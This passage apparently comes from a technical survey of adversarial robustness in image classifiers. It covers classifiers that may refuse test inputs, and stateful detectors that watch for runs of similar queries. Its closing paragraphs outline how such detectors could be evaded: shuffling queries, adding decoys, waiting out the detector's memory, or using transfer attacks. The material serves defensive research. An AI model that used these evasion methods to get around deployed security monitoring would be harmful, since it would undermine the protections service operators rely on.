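Here d is the VC dimension of the set of rules, the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. For rules of the form "B from this number upwards", d is 1. For intervals on a line it is 2, because an interval can't include the outer two of three points without the middle one. For intervals with p = 0.01, τ is 7.6% with 10,000 training and 10,000 test examples, and 0.9% with a million of each. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the √(d/n) rate is unavoidable in the worst case and that a large training set can't make up for a small test set. Ordinary learning, where training and test data come from the same source, has the much better rate of d/n.

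The guarantee depends on three assumptions that are hard to meet with photographs:

- The set of rules has to be simple. With 50,000 training images, as in CIFAR-10, the bound exceeds 100% once d is above about 1,500, and the VC dimension of a modern network is far higher.
- One of the rules has to be right about every input. If the best rule is wrong 1% of the time, no algorithm can guarantee that both errors and refusals stay below about 3.5%.
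- The correct label of a given input must not change between training and use.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how many of the attacker's own inputs the system refuses. If an attacker replaces 60% of the batch, the system may refuse all of those inputs, so it avoids mistakes but isn't guaranteed to keep answering.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a simplified version on eight lower-case handwritten letters. For each letter, the attacker took one image that the classifier got wrong and made 3,000 copies, each with one pixel changed very slightly. The copies made up half the test set. The system trained a second model to tell training images from test images and refused those that clearly belonged to the test set. With a suitable threshold, it rarely refused ordinary letters and rarely mislabelled the images it accepted.

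They compared it with SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to refuse but judges each image separately. When the other half of the test set consisted of capital letters, SelectiveNet mislabelled only 0.81%. Its reported error rate against the copied images was 76.78%. That is too high for a test set that was half ordinary letters, so it probably describes the copies alone. Either way, an attacker who finds one mistake can repeat it to beat any system that judges images one at a time.

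The learner by Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, described earlier, can also refuse to answer and uses an unlabelled test batch. The best ordinary classifier now does slightly better on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 without doing either, though the learner would presumably improve with a better network.

### Watching for runs of similar queries

An attacker who can't see a network's weights may have to query it many times with slightly different versions of the same image. Attacks that use only the network's predicted label can take tens of thousands of queries. A service that stores past queries can look for these runs of similar images without having to find anything unusual in the final adversarial image. It can then block or investigate the account.

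Similarity alone is a poor signal, because a fixed camera also sends long runs of nearly identical images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) adds a second check. The detector compares small pieces of each new image with pieces of earlier ones, after coarsely rounding the pixel values with secret randomness. Once it has collected at least 15 similar queries, it examines the probability the network gave the first image's class on each query. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so these probabilities should be related over time, while those of harmless frames should vary independently.

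The check is a standard statistical test, the Ljung–Box test, which computes

Q = n(n + 2) · Σₖ ρₖ² / (n − k)

where n is the number of queries and ρₖ is the correlation between the sequence and itself shifted by k places. With 15 queries, a shift of one place and a correlation of 0.6, Q is 6.6 and the p-value is about 0.01. With a correlation of 0.5, the p-value is about 0.03. Lee and colleagues flag sequences with a p-value below 0.025, so only the first would count as an attack.

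They mixed the first 50 queries of attacks into thousands of ordinary images and camera stills, and compared their detector with Blacklight, an earlier detector that uses only similarity. The table averages the results over five attacks.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, attack queries flagged | CIFAR-10, flagged queries that were harmless | ImageNet, attack queries flagged | ImageNet, flagged queries that were harmless |
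|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, default settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| New detector | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Lee and colleagues' 6% false positive rate is the share of flagged queries that were harmless, so it depends on how common attacks are. If there were a tenth as many attack queries and the detector flagged the same number of harmless ones, the rate would be about 39%. On average, the detector found an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, long before most attacks would succeed. In a separate test, it flagged all 100 attack sequences on each dataset and none of the 300 harmless ones, which included successive frames from a camera. These frames may not have covered every harmless trend, though. As a car drives slowly towards a stop sign, the probability of "stop sign" should rise steadily from frame to frame,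 much as it might in an attack.

The adaptive test was narrower than the paper's claim of robustness. Lee and colleagues used OARS, a 2023 method that probes a detector to learn how much noise to add to its queries so that they don't look similar. With 50,000 queries per image, two attacks using OARS never succeeded against the new detector, but succeeded on 35% and 55% of ImageNet images against Blacklight. On CIFAR-10 they never succeeded against Blacklight either, so that result doesn't distinguish the two detectors. The test used only 20 images per dataset, so seeing no successes is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 14%.

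They also ran the test only against the similarity check. The full detector flags a sequence only if it fails both checks, so an attacker needs to get past only one. Shuffling the queries or mixing in decoys may be enough to stop the probabilities from looking related over time. Lee and colleagues argue that evading their detector would take so much noise that the attack would be useless, but this argument applies only to the similarity check. An attacker might also wait between queries, because when the detector's memory fills up, it discards the sequences that have gone longest without a new match.

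The detector also can't catch attacks that don't require a series of queries. An attacker can build the adversarial example on a substitute network and submit it once. Lee and colleagues don't test these transfer attacks because they consider them expensive and dependent on training data similar to the target's. A service that relied on query history would still need another defence against transfer attacks.
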